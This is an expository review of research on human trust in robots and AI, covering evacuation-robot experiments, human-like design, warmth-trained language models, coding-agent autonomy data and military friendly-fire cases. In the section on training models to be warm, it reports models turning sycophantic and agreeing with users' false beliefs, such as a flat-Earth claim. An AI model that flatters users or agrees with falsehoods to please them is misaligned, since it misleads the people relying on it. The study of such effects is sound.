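*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a Georgia Tech news release, quotes Wagner as saying that people seem to think such robots "know more about the world than they really do". That may be so, but following the robot in the main experiment was not clearly a mistake, because it pointed to an exit. Its earlier failure had delayed people a little and put nobody in danger. The sample of 13 people was also small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had gone wrong, there is about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it.

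Further trials come closer to showing that people accept wrong output. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Only six people took part in the trials with wrong directions, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. The slides also report that few participants noticed the exit sign and that participants rated the emergency low for realism. Some may have followed the robot because they assumed that the smoke was part of the study and that the study required them to follow.

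A larger study gave a similar result. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with a robot, which then offered to lead people to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. The high rate of following in 2016 is therefore less likely to have been luck, although this result doesn't show how people respond to a robot they have already seen fail.

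The virtual and physical experiments probably had different results because people faced different choices. In the virtual building, they had to decide in advance whether they wanted a robot, and knew the odds of surviving without one. In the physical experiment, a brightly lit robot was already showing them where to go in the smoke, and many seem not to have considered an alternative. Georgia Tech suggests that the robot became an authority figure. If so, people might have followed a flashing arrow just as readily. The researchers did not compare the robot with a sign, a person or a less human-like machine, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its arms made people more likely to follow it.

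People can also comply with a robot they doubt. Wagner describes a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students later said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in.

### Friendly manners and useful tones of voice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) gives the clearest evidence that people rely on unreliable human-like machines. Participants made simulated life-or-death decisions about ambiguous targets and then heard whether an AI agent agreed. The agents introduced themselves as fallible, and their advice was random. Participants still often changed their minds when an agent disagreed. In the second of two experiments, the researchers varied how human the agents looked and how sociably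 they behaved. Sociable behaviour raised trust modestly, and a human-like body made little difference.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone and switches to the agent's answer in half of their disagreements with an agent whose advice is random. Their accuracy falls to 60%. If a friendlier manner raises the switching rate to 60%, accuracy falls to 58%. The friendlier manner accounts for 2 of the 12 percentage points lost, and the other 10 come from following the agent at the original rate.

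*Talking body* (2024), an article on the bodies and voices of artificial agents, cites an experiment in which a "smiling voice" increased people's trust in an agent and sustained it even when they had evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. As with de Visser's advisers, the human-like feature seems to have made people less responsive to the agent's record.

A voice can also help people tell good advice from bad if its tone reflects whether the advice is correct. Carter and colleagues asked 98 students to identify ships through a simulated periscope, with advice from a system called SAM. The advice was correct for half of the 96 ships: all those in clear weather, half of those in haze and none in fog. Some students saw a humanoid robot on the screen and others saw a camera lens. SAM spoke in a monotone, with a rising and falling tone that meant nothing, or with a tone that rose like a question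 whenever part of the advice was wrong.

Carter and colleagues use the term trust calibration for their main measure, which is called discrimination here. It compares how often students accepted right advice with how often they accepted wrong advice, on a scale called d-prime. The average was 2.06 for the monotone voice, 2.16 for the meaningless tones and 4.54 for the informative ones. A score of 2 corresponds, for example, to accepting 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice, and a score of 4.5 to about 99% and 1%.

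The comparison between the monotone and the meaningless tones is the best evidence here about human-likeness. Students thought the varied voice sounded more human, but it did not make them noticeably better or worse at spotting SAM's mistakes. The robot's face had no detectable effect on trust or discrimination either, but that is weaker evidence because students who saw the face did not rate SAM as any more human-like than those who saw the lens. In a follow-up, 17 other people compared the two pictures and found the face more human.

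The informative voice was an unrealistically good guide, since it rose every time SAM was wrong and never when SAM was right. A system that could detect its own errors this reliably could correct some of them. Carter and colleagues say that the medium is not essential, so a red light would presumably have worked too. Their result supports telling operators when a machine's output is uncertain. But a machine that sounds confident when it is wrong could mislead people who have learned to listen for signs of doubt.

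### How much human-like features matter

In a meta-analysis pooling the results of 11 articles, Peter Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust in it, with a correlation of .34, Robinette and colleagues report. Eileen Roesler and colleagues later pooled 78 studies of human-like design in robots, with about 6,000 participants. *Talking body* reports that they found a medium positive effect of human-like design on people's responses to robots, including their trust. Carter and colleagues describe an older analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies of on-screen faces, in which having a face explained only about 2% of the variation in both attitudes and behaviour.

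These figures are easier to compare in standard deviations. If half the people in a study had a good robot and half a bad one, a correlation of .34 would mean a difference in trust of about 0.7 standard deviations. A medium effect is conventionally about 0.5, and an effect that explains 2% of the variation is about 0.3. Performance has the larger effect, but not by enough for designers to ignore appearance.

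However, the ranking could change with the experiments, because the effect of performance depends on how much the researchers varied it. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time may not earn noticeably more trust than one that succeeds 80%, while a robot that never succeeds will lose nearly everyone's trust. A face could therefore matter more than performance when success rates are close, and much less when one robot always fails. The pooled figures do not show how often either kind of change led people to accept wrong output. *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust* (2025) cites a further analysis by Kaplan and colleagues of 65 studies of trust in AI, in which the AI's performance and attributes, the user's own characteristics and the setting all significantly affected trust.

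Human-like features also seem to affect what people say more than what they do. Carter and colleagues reviewed experiments in which a human-like design did not change attention or reliance, including some with a simulated bomb-disposal robot and a drone that looked for potholes. In another experiment, which used an investment game, people preferred partners with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. Experience may weaken even the effect on reported trust. Novices reported more trust in a robot that moved its head like a person, but the difference disappeared once they understood what the robot could do.

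*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from September 2026, covers five studies of human-like features with an average of 197 participants. Four were experiments, and several found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. For example, giving an agent a voice that did not match its appearance did not change trusting behaviour, and human-like explanations produced no more trust than other kinds. One experiment found that warmth built more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, while competence mattered more in machine-like ones. This would be worrying if it held for operators, because it is much easier to give a system a warm manner than to make it competent.

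The fifth study asked people about a virtual assistant they already used. Those who saw it as more human-like reported more trust in its integrity. But people who trust an assistant may come to see it as more human, so the survey cannot show which came first. Conversational AI with a personality, which people may use for months, presents the same problem.

### Whether people judge machines more strictly

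Another interpretation of the evidence is that people judge machines more strictly than they judge one another and lose trust in them faster after an error. If so, the usual danger is under-trust, and human-like features may help correct it. De Visser and colleagues' finding that people lost trust more slowly in human-like advisers than in computers supports the first part of this interpretation. Both sides can accept that result and still disagree about whether people trusted the computers too little or the human-like advisers too much.

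Some people are wary of machines before anything has gone wrong. In the virtual building, 85% of participants chose the robot in the first round when they could lose only a bonus, compared with 70% in the simulated emergency. Many explained that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. Israeli military personnel were also less willing to approve strikes based on information from an AI than from an intelligence officer.

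But reluctance to follow a machine shows a double standard only if people are less reluctant to follow a human who makes the same errors. The evacuation experiments couldn't test this because none included a human guide. The vocabulary experiment included a human adviser and found little evidence that trust in the human was more resilient. West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and a human analyst. People may therefore hold machines to a stricter standard in some tasks, but they don't do so as a general rule.

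The cause of a failure should also affect how people respond to it. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compare how trust recovers after a human or robot partner lets someone down, either by mistake or through a deliberate trade-off. A squad member who leaves a flank unguarded to help a casualty has made a choice that others may respect or resent. If a robot did the same, its operator would first have to work out whether it was following a priority or malfunctioning.

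A stricter standard for a machine can be reasonable when its errors are more likely to recur than a person's. An analyst who misreads a ship in fog may have been tired, and might get the next one right. SAM misread every ship in fog, so one such error was good evidence that it would make another in fog, but not that it would make one in clear weather, where it was always right. A student who stopped trusting SAM completely after seeing it fail in fog could have rejected correct advice on up to 48 ships, 32 in clear weather and 16 in haze. Continuing to trust it despite the error would have meant accepting more wrong advice in fog.

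## Language-model agents as workmates

Students could work out when to doubt SAM, the ship-identification adviser, because its errors depended on the weather. Language-model agents rarely fail in such a visible pattern. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. An agent built on one can also take actions, such as searching the web or editing a software project's files. People direct these agents in ordinary language, and the replies may include praise, apologies, concern and a figure for how sure the agent is.

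Designers of earlier machines could change a voice or a face without affecting the machine's performance. In a language model, the same process produces the friendly manner and the answer, so changing one can alter the other. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, instructed a small Llama model to be warm in every reply. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65%, while its score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. Someone who had learned to trust the warm version on arithmetic would have had no sign that it was worse at medical reasoning.

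Reliability also changes when a company replaces one version of a model with another, so distrust based on earlier failures can become outdated. For the fact-checking experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) needed questions that chatbots get wrong. They tried a collection of questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

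Operators' trust can also become outdated when an agent is updated, even if the new version is better on average. Suppose an operator gives an agent 900 routine tasks and 100 unusual ones. The old version gets 95% of the routine tasks and 90% of the unusual ones right, and the new version gets 99% and 70%. Total errors fall from 55 to 39, but errors on the unusual tasks triple from 10 to 30. An operator who reasonably concludes that the agent has improved, and so checks its work less, will miss more of the errors on unusual tasks.

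### Attributing intelligence and feelings

Many people credit these agents with a mind because they converse so well. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether this makes people follow a model's advice. In the study, 410 Americans answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as people were on their own.

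Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. They gave it an average of 59 for states related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness and fear. People who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched to its answer about 3 percentage points more often when it disagreed with them. People who rated its capacity for experience higher switched somewhat less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, at least on factual questions.

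People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious reported more general trust in it (r = .25) but were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (r = −.10). A survey alone would have suggested that believing a machine is conscious makes people rely on it.

Participants who happened to get more accurate advice from ChatGPT neither rated it as more intelligent nor followed it more often. They had little chance to learn how accurate it was, because the program checked whether they remembered the advice but gave no feedback on whether it was right. In effect, they relied on ChatGPT's reputation. They switched answers in 58% of disagreements and ended with the same accuracy they had started with, since an adviser as accurate as the participant will be right in about half of their disagreements.

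Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not try to change them, so something else, such as enthusiasm for technology, may explain why some people both rated ChatGPT as intelligent and took its advice. The negative link with feelings may also depend on the task, since people might value a capacity for emotion in an adviser on relationships.

### Training a model to be warm

Companies often train their models to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They used the rewritten conversations to fine-tune five models, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, and compared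 each model's answers before and after.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), reports increases of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average was 7.4 points. The abstract's range of "10 to 30" is higher than any of these figures.

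The gap widened when users seemed to need support, to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without new training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

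Shi and colleagues argue that warmth is not the root cause of the drop in performance. When they fine-tuned three models on conversations from the same public source without changing the original replies, performance still fell on many tests. Llama's mathematics score dropped from 39% to 25% after this neutral training but rose to 41% after the warm version. They argue that training on long chats prepares models poorly for short factual questions. On four tests similar to those Ibrahim and colleagues used, the three warm models scored below their neutral counterparts in only four of 12 comparisons.

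But Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and the damage from so much mismatched training could hide a smaller effect of warmth. Their second experiment reduced this problem by using examples that resembled the tests. Mathematics and trivia scores then hardly changed in most cases. However, uniform warmth lowered all three scores, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the researchers matched the tone to the subject, two of these scores fell by less and the third rose by 20 points.

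Together, the experiments suggest that a model can be both warm and accurate if its makers train it carefully, but that making it warm about everything risks making it less accurate. Operators cannot tell from a model's tone whether careless training has reduced its accuracy, because it sounds just as friendly either way.

### Whether warmth raises trust while accuracy falls

Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether people trusted the warm models more. If the same training raised trust and lowered accuracy, people would place more trust in less accurate models. A study of financial advice comes closest to showing both effects.

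In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 31 people discussed four shares with an extroverted AI adviser and four with a conscientious one. They then ranked the shares by how much they wanted to buy them for an imaginary investor. Rankings made with the extroverted adviser had a correlation of 0.12 with an expert's ranking of the same shares, compared with 0.26 for the conscientious one. Yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, rating their willingness at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9 (p = .005).

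The evidence is weaker than it looks. Rank correlations over four items vary a great deal by chance. With about 30 people, the observed gap between the two averages was 0.14, with a standard error of roughly 0.15. Emotional trust was clearly higher for the extroverted adviser only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood fairly well. Trust in the advisers' competence did not differ. The extroverted adviser also had instructions to be less conscientious, so any loss of quality may not be due to its friendliness.

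A more troubling result in the same study came from people who used two advisers, one that knew the investor's preferences and one that did not. Among those whose preferences the first adviser had recorded successfully, it led to much better rankings (0.48 compared with 0.11). But Takayanagi and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people trusted the two. The participants knew little about finance and saw no outcomes that could have shown them one adviser was worse.

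*The Decision to Verify* tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth while holding its accuracy constant. Its 199 participants answered six hard questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. For half the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm (p = .030). Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of them from the warm chatbot.

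Warmth raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though the effect narrowly missed significance (p = .057). This suggests that warmth made people rely on the chatbot more in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had no significant effect on their accuracy.

The same researchers later got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In that study, 407 people read experts' advice on a risk budget for an imaginary flood barrier and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Most people who had approved the budget changed their minds, whichever assistant they talked to. Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on decisions. There was no right answer about the barrier, so their change of mind can't count as over-trust.

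No single study, then, convincingly shows that warmth both raises trust and lowers accuracy. If it did both, operators would accept more errors. Suppose a neutral model gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and an operator accepts half of those errors, or 10. If warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points and doubled the odds that the operator accepts an error, the operator would accept about 18. Researchers could test this by giving people one of Ibrahim and colleagues' models, from either before or after its warmth training, and recording how many errors it makes and how many of those errors people accept.

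### Agents at work

Working with an agent every day may not teach people how good it is. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sixteen experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

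That slowdown is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than current ones. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, leaned towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Speed also differs from reliability, since an agent can be right and still slow people down while they wait for its work and check it. Even so, the first trial shows that skilled people can finish a job with a tool and misjudge whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

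In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly paired people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. People paired with agents produced more per person, and their advertisements had better text but worse images. If they handed images to the agent as readily as text, their reliance did not follow its strengths. The experiments measured output and teamwork, but not how well people expected the agent to do each job.

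### Approving more and interrupting more

The largest record of people working with an agent comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. People who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later Anthropic report on about 400,000 sessions. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent act without asking.

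Anthropic's 2026 analysis found that new users gave this blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports. They did so in 9% of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent stops), compared with 5% among people who had used it about ten times.

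Anthropic describes the gradual rise in blanket approval as a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may have been changing the default settings to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier). Interruptions also rose, and Anthropic interprets the two trends together as people no longer reviewing every action and stepping in only when needed, according to CFA UK's summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. That is plausible, because a user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing, while one who has given blanket approval can only interrupt, so more blanket approval would naturally lead to more interruptions.

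The same figures also fit complacency. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 turns, and two experienced users each interrupt 9% of turns. One user stops eight of the errors and misses two, while the other interrupts at random, stopping about one and missing nine.

A rise in interruptions per turn may not mean closer supervision. If turns grew from four actions to ten as users stopped approving each one, interruptions could rise from 5 to 9 per 100 turns while falling from 1.25 to 0.9 per 100 actions. The people who reach 750 sessions are also not typical of those who start. Suppose 20% of new users always give blanket approval, the rest never do, and the first group is three times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Blanket approval would then rise to 43% among experienced users even if no one changed their habits.

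To tell good checking from complacency, researchers would need to know which actions were wrong, for example from later tests or from code that someone had to undo. They could then count how many interruptions followed an error and how many errors nobody stopped. Following the same users over time would separate changes in their behavior from changes in who keeps using the agent. Researchers could also check whether users withhold blanket approval from risky jobs, such as deleting data. Planting a few harmless errors would give the clearest answer, because the researchers would know what each user should have caught.

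There is one hint in the record that users carry trust over from one model to the next. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, and the growth was smooth across model releases. If users had judged each new model afresh, run times might have jumped when a better one appeared. According to CFA UK, Anthropic concludes that better models do not fully explain the increase. But users may also have been giving the agent longer jobs.

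Anthropic also argues that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle, which would be under-trust. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but that estimate is for a 50% success rate. Users who supervise an agent on tasks it fails half the time may be judging its reliability correctly. Anthropic sells these models and gains when people use them more.

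### Whether people check the answers that are wrong

The chatbot fact-checking experiment has some of the data that the coding record lacks. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened, and the researchers knew which of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The researchers detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked ordinary websites less.

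Whether people checked answers therefore depended mostly on personal habit. They looked things up more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were poor judges of that. Those who thought a question was hard for it rejected more of its wrong answers and also more of its right ones. A general opinion of the chatbot's ability can't show which answers are wrong, so it leads to both over-reliance and under-reliance. Developers may do better, because software often fails in ways they can see.

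People with more practice and quicker feedback did much better in a trivia tournament. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI agents known only by nicknames. The agents had different strengths, and their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and explanation, and gave a final answer.

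Alone, the teams were right 43% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time. Together they were right 82% of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two agents to follow would have reached only 78%, so the players clearly added something. They switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and failed to take an available right answer in 3.9% of the cases where they had started out wrong.

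These low error rates partly reflect easy decisions. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in one, which made good advice hard to reject, and it took an agent's answer 96% of the time. Decisions were harder when a team had a wrong answer and one of the agents agreed with it, because that agreement can make a team more certain of its mistake. In those cases, teams missed the right answer from the other agent 64.5% of the time.

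Teams seemed to get better with practice at telling which agent was right. When the two agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Guessing would give 50%, so the low starting figure suggests that the first round was unusually difficult or had few such cases. The true improvement may therefore be smaller. Teams also learned which agents were good. At the in-person event, the order in which they picked agents correlated strongly with the points those agents earned (0.76). The correlation was weaker online (0.57), where players talked less about the agents between games, but with only eight agents at each event, that difference could be chance.

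Players also had to decide when to let an agent act alone. On other questions, an agent could answer without asking anyone, and if it was wrong, the team lost points and its chance to reply. Teams could silence an agent for the rest of the game. One team did so after its agent, with 90% confidence, identified a man in "a multi-colored top hat" as Willy Wonka instead of Christ.

Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents. Gor and colleagues compared when teams silenced agents with the best possible timing, which nobody could have known in advance. Teams acted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. The early decisions were further off, by almost ten questions on average, because a team that silenced an agent after a bad start lost all the correct answers the agent would have given later. The ninth team, a strong one, did worse by silencing agents because it gave up on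 them too readily.

The tournament is the best evidence here that people can learn a language-model agent's reliability. But it had conditions that many workplaces lack, including clear right answers, prompt feedback, expert players who wanted to win, and agents that nobody updated during the two hours.

### Whether stated uncertainty helps

An agent that reported its own uncertainty accurately could show operators which answers to check, as SAM's rising tone did. The trivia agents' confidence scores were much less useful. In one case, an agent answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, "nitrogen", with 87%. When teams relied on the scores, they were right 52% of the time. Each agent produced its scores differently, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

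Explanations could also mislead. Players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated words from the question. An explanation that showed a good understanding of the question was a better sign that the answer was right. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were useful both for persuading players and for indicating a right answer, and they helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

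How an agent presents its uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty information, while others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

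The shading was based on the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote. A word with a probability of 80% got an uncertainty score of 20%. The score measures how predictable the word was to the model, not whether the statement is true, so a common misconception can get a low uncertainty score.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more than people who saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because the unshaded words looked verified. The single score and the step-by-step scores did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used scores of the quality that current methods produce, including some that indicated too much confidence in wrong answers, so their results don't show what better scores could do.

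Plain words may sometimes work better than numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a model when it was wrong more effectively than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. The first phrase sounds more like a colleague admitting doubt, which is useful when the doubt is real. But if a company trains a model to sound unsure about everything, users will reject good answers too.

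People who saw the step-by-step scores also searched the web and opened the supplied links less often. They seem to have relied on the model's reported uncertainty instead of checking, although in this experiment only an outside source could have exposed an error made with high confidence.

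## Military decisions based on wrong machine output

Laboratory researchers know which answers are wrong and can count how often people accept them, whereas military investigators work backwards from one disastrous decision. They may establish that someone acted on wrong output, but they can show over-trust only with evidence of what the operators believed at the time. People can act on output without much trust in the machine because they have no time or way to check it, or because they have been ordered to act. West Point cadets followed roughly one in twelve pieces of wrong advice when no lives were at stake, and Army aviators more readily followed prompts to use automation when they were busy.

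### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar display marked it with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The supposed missile appeared to be heading straight at the crew. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

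According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British inquiry traced the wrong symbol to the Patriot's software. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The aircraft did not answer the query because its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the crew did not know about.

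The Patriot crew had few other ways to check. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, although IFF equipment without power might not have answered that signal either. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture.

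The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may be measured from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But a crew that expected a missile to hit them could hardly have relied on the software to correct itself in time.

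On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, where staff also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two missiles to be fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

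Agreement between two batteries is weaker evidence if their errors share a cause. If each battery mislabelled one friendly aircraft in a hundred, and their errors were independent, both would mislabel the same aircraft only once in 10,000. But if the same feature of an aircraft's flight caused both errors, the second report would add almost nothing to the first. US Central Command's summary did not explain what had misled the operators.

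### Whether the Patriot crews trusted the system too much

The best evidence of over-trust concerns the Army as an institution. Hawley reports that tests had shown the Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but crews' training never covered this, and they went on believing that it would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. The Patriot had also gained a good reputation from its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and its users learned to value "trusting the system without question".

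The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, and the British board both found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, trust based on the Patriot's reputation was unwarranted if that reputation stayed the same after tests exposed the system's faults.

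This evidence does not measure what the crews believed when they fired. Hawley's team read inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people and watched training, but Hawley gives no trust ratings or testimony from those crews. The phrase "absolute trust in automation" was Major General Michael Vane's description of the problem when he asked the laboratory to investigate. Hawley also warns against blaming the crews too much, since in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do.

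The main alternative explanation is that a crew could have fired with little trust in the symbol. Suppose a real missile would kill ten soldiers, a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, and firing would always stop a real missile. Firing would then lead to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance of a real missile exceeded one in six, so a crew that thought the symbol was probably wrong might still fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew who hit the Tornado had acted within the rules and in what they perceived as self-defence. The crews who fired at the F/A-18 had an order.

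Crews could also have known how accurately the software classified aircraft and still trusted its alarms too much. The Defense Science Board reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 2,000 as a missile, it would have produced about 20 false alarms alongside nine real ones. It would have classified 99.95% of friendly flights correctly, yet fewer than a third of its alarms would have been real. The board noted that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, in which far more of the alarms would be real.

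Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which Hawley reports as a friendly-fire rate of 18%. This figure doesn't measure how often crews accepted false alarms, because it leaves out the alarms they rejected. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft showed up on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If crews had seen 50 such false alarms and fired on two, for example, they would have acted on only 4% of them.

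Rejected alarms rarely become public. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an exception from 1983, when a computerised warning system detected an apparent American missile launch and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report it.

Soldiers come to trust one another in several ways, of which reputation appears most clearly in the Patriot inquiries. Crews were also familiar with the system, but mainly through routine drills that did not teach them to identify false alarms. The crew who fired at the Tornado believed that they and their equipment were in the same danger. Neither Hawley nor the British board suggests that this belief made the crew trust the equipment more, and the danger alone was a reason to fire quickly.

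After the shootings, the British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The U.S. Army (2004) announced changes to hardware, software and procedures. It also tested a larger command post with a fuller air picture, which could make the decision to fire instead of leaving it to two people in a van. But according to Hawley, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" when a unit tested the command post with new software. Hawley also thought the test crews' training was inadequate.

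### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's radar and weapons-control system, Aegis, tracked the airliner accurately. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony.

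| | Ship's recordings | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III only, which airliners use | Mode II as well, which suggested an F-14 |
| Height around launch | About 12,950 feet and rising | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, and falling |
| Speed around launch | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

The crew began to misidentify the airliner when an operator's IFF device picked up a Mode II code that they associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, because the operator had to move the device's search area by hand to follow the airliner. A sailor then checked the flight schedule and found no such flight, partly because the room was dark and the airliner was late, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

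The crew had correct information about the aircraft's altitude and did not use it. One operator repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending while his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that he had perceived what he expected, because he was under stress and certain that he faced an F-14. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on the reports without checking his own console. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable. The captain said his confidence in this officer, who had served on the ship for five years, had confirmed the threat for him.

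This testimony is direct evidence that familiarity shaped a decision, but the familiarity built trust in people rather than machines. It does not show that the crew distrusted Aegis, since they relied on its radar throughout the engagement. The air-defence officer never looked at the console, so he did not compare it with his crewmates' word and decide that it was wrong.

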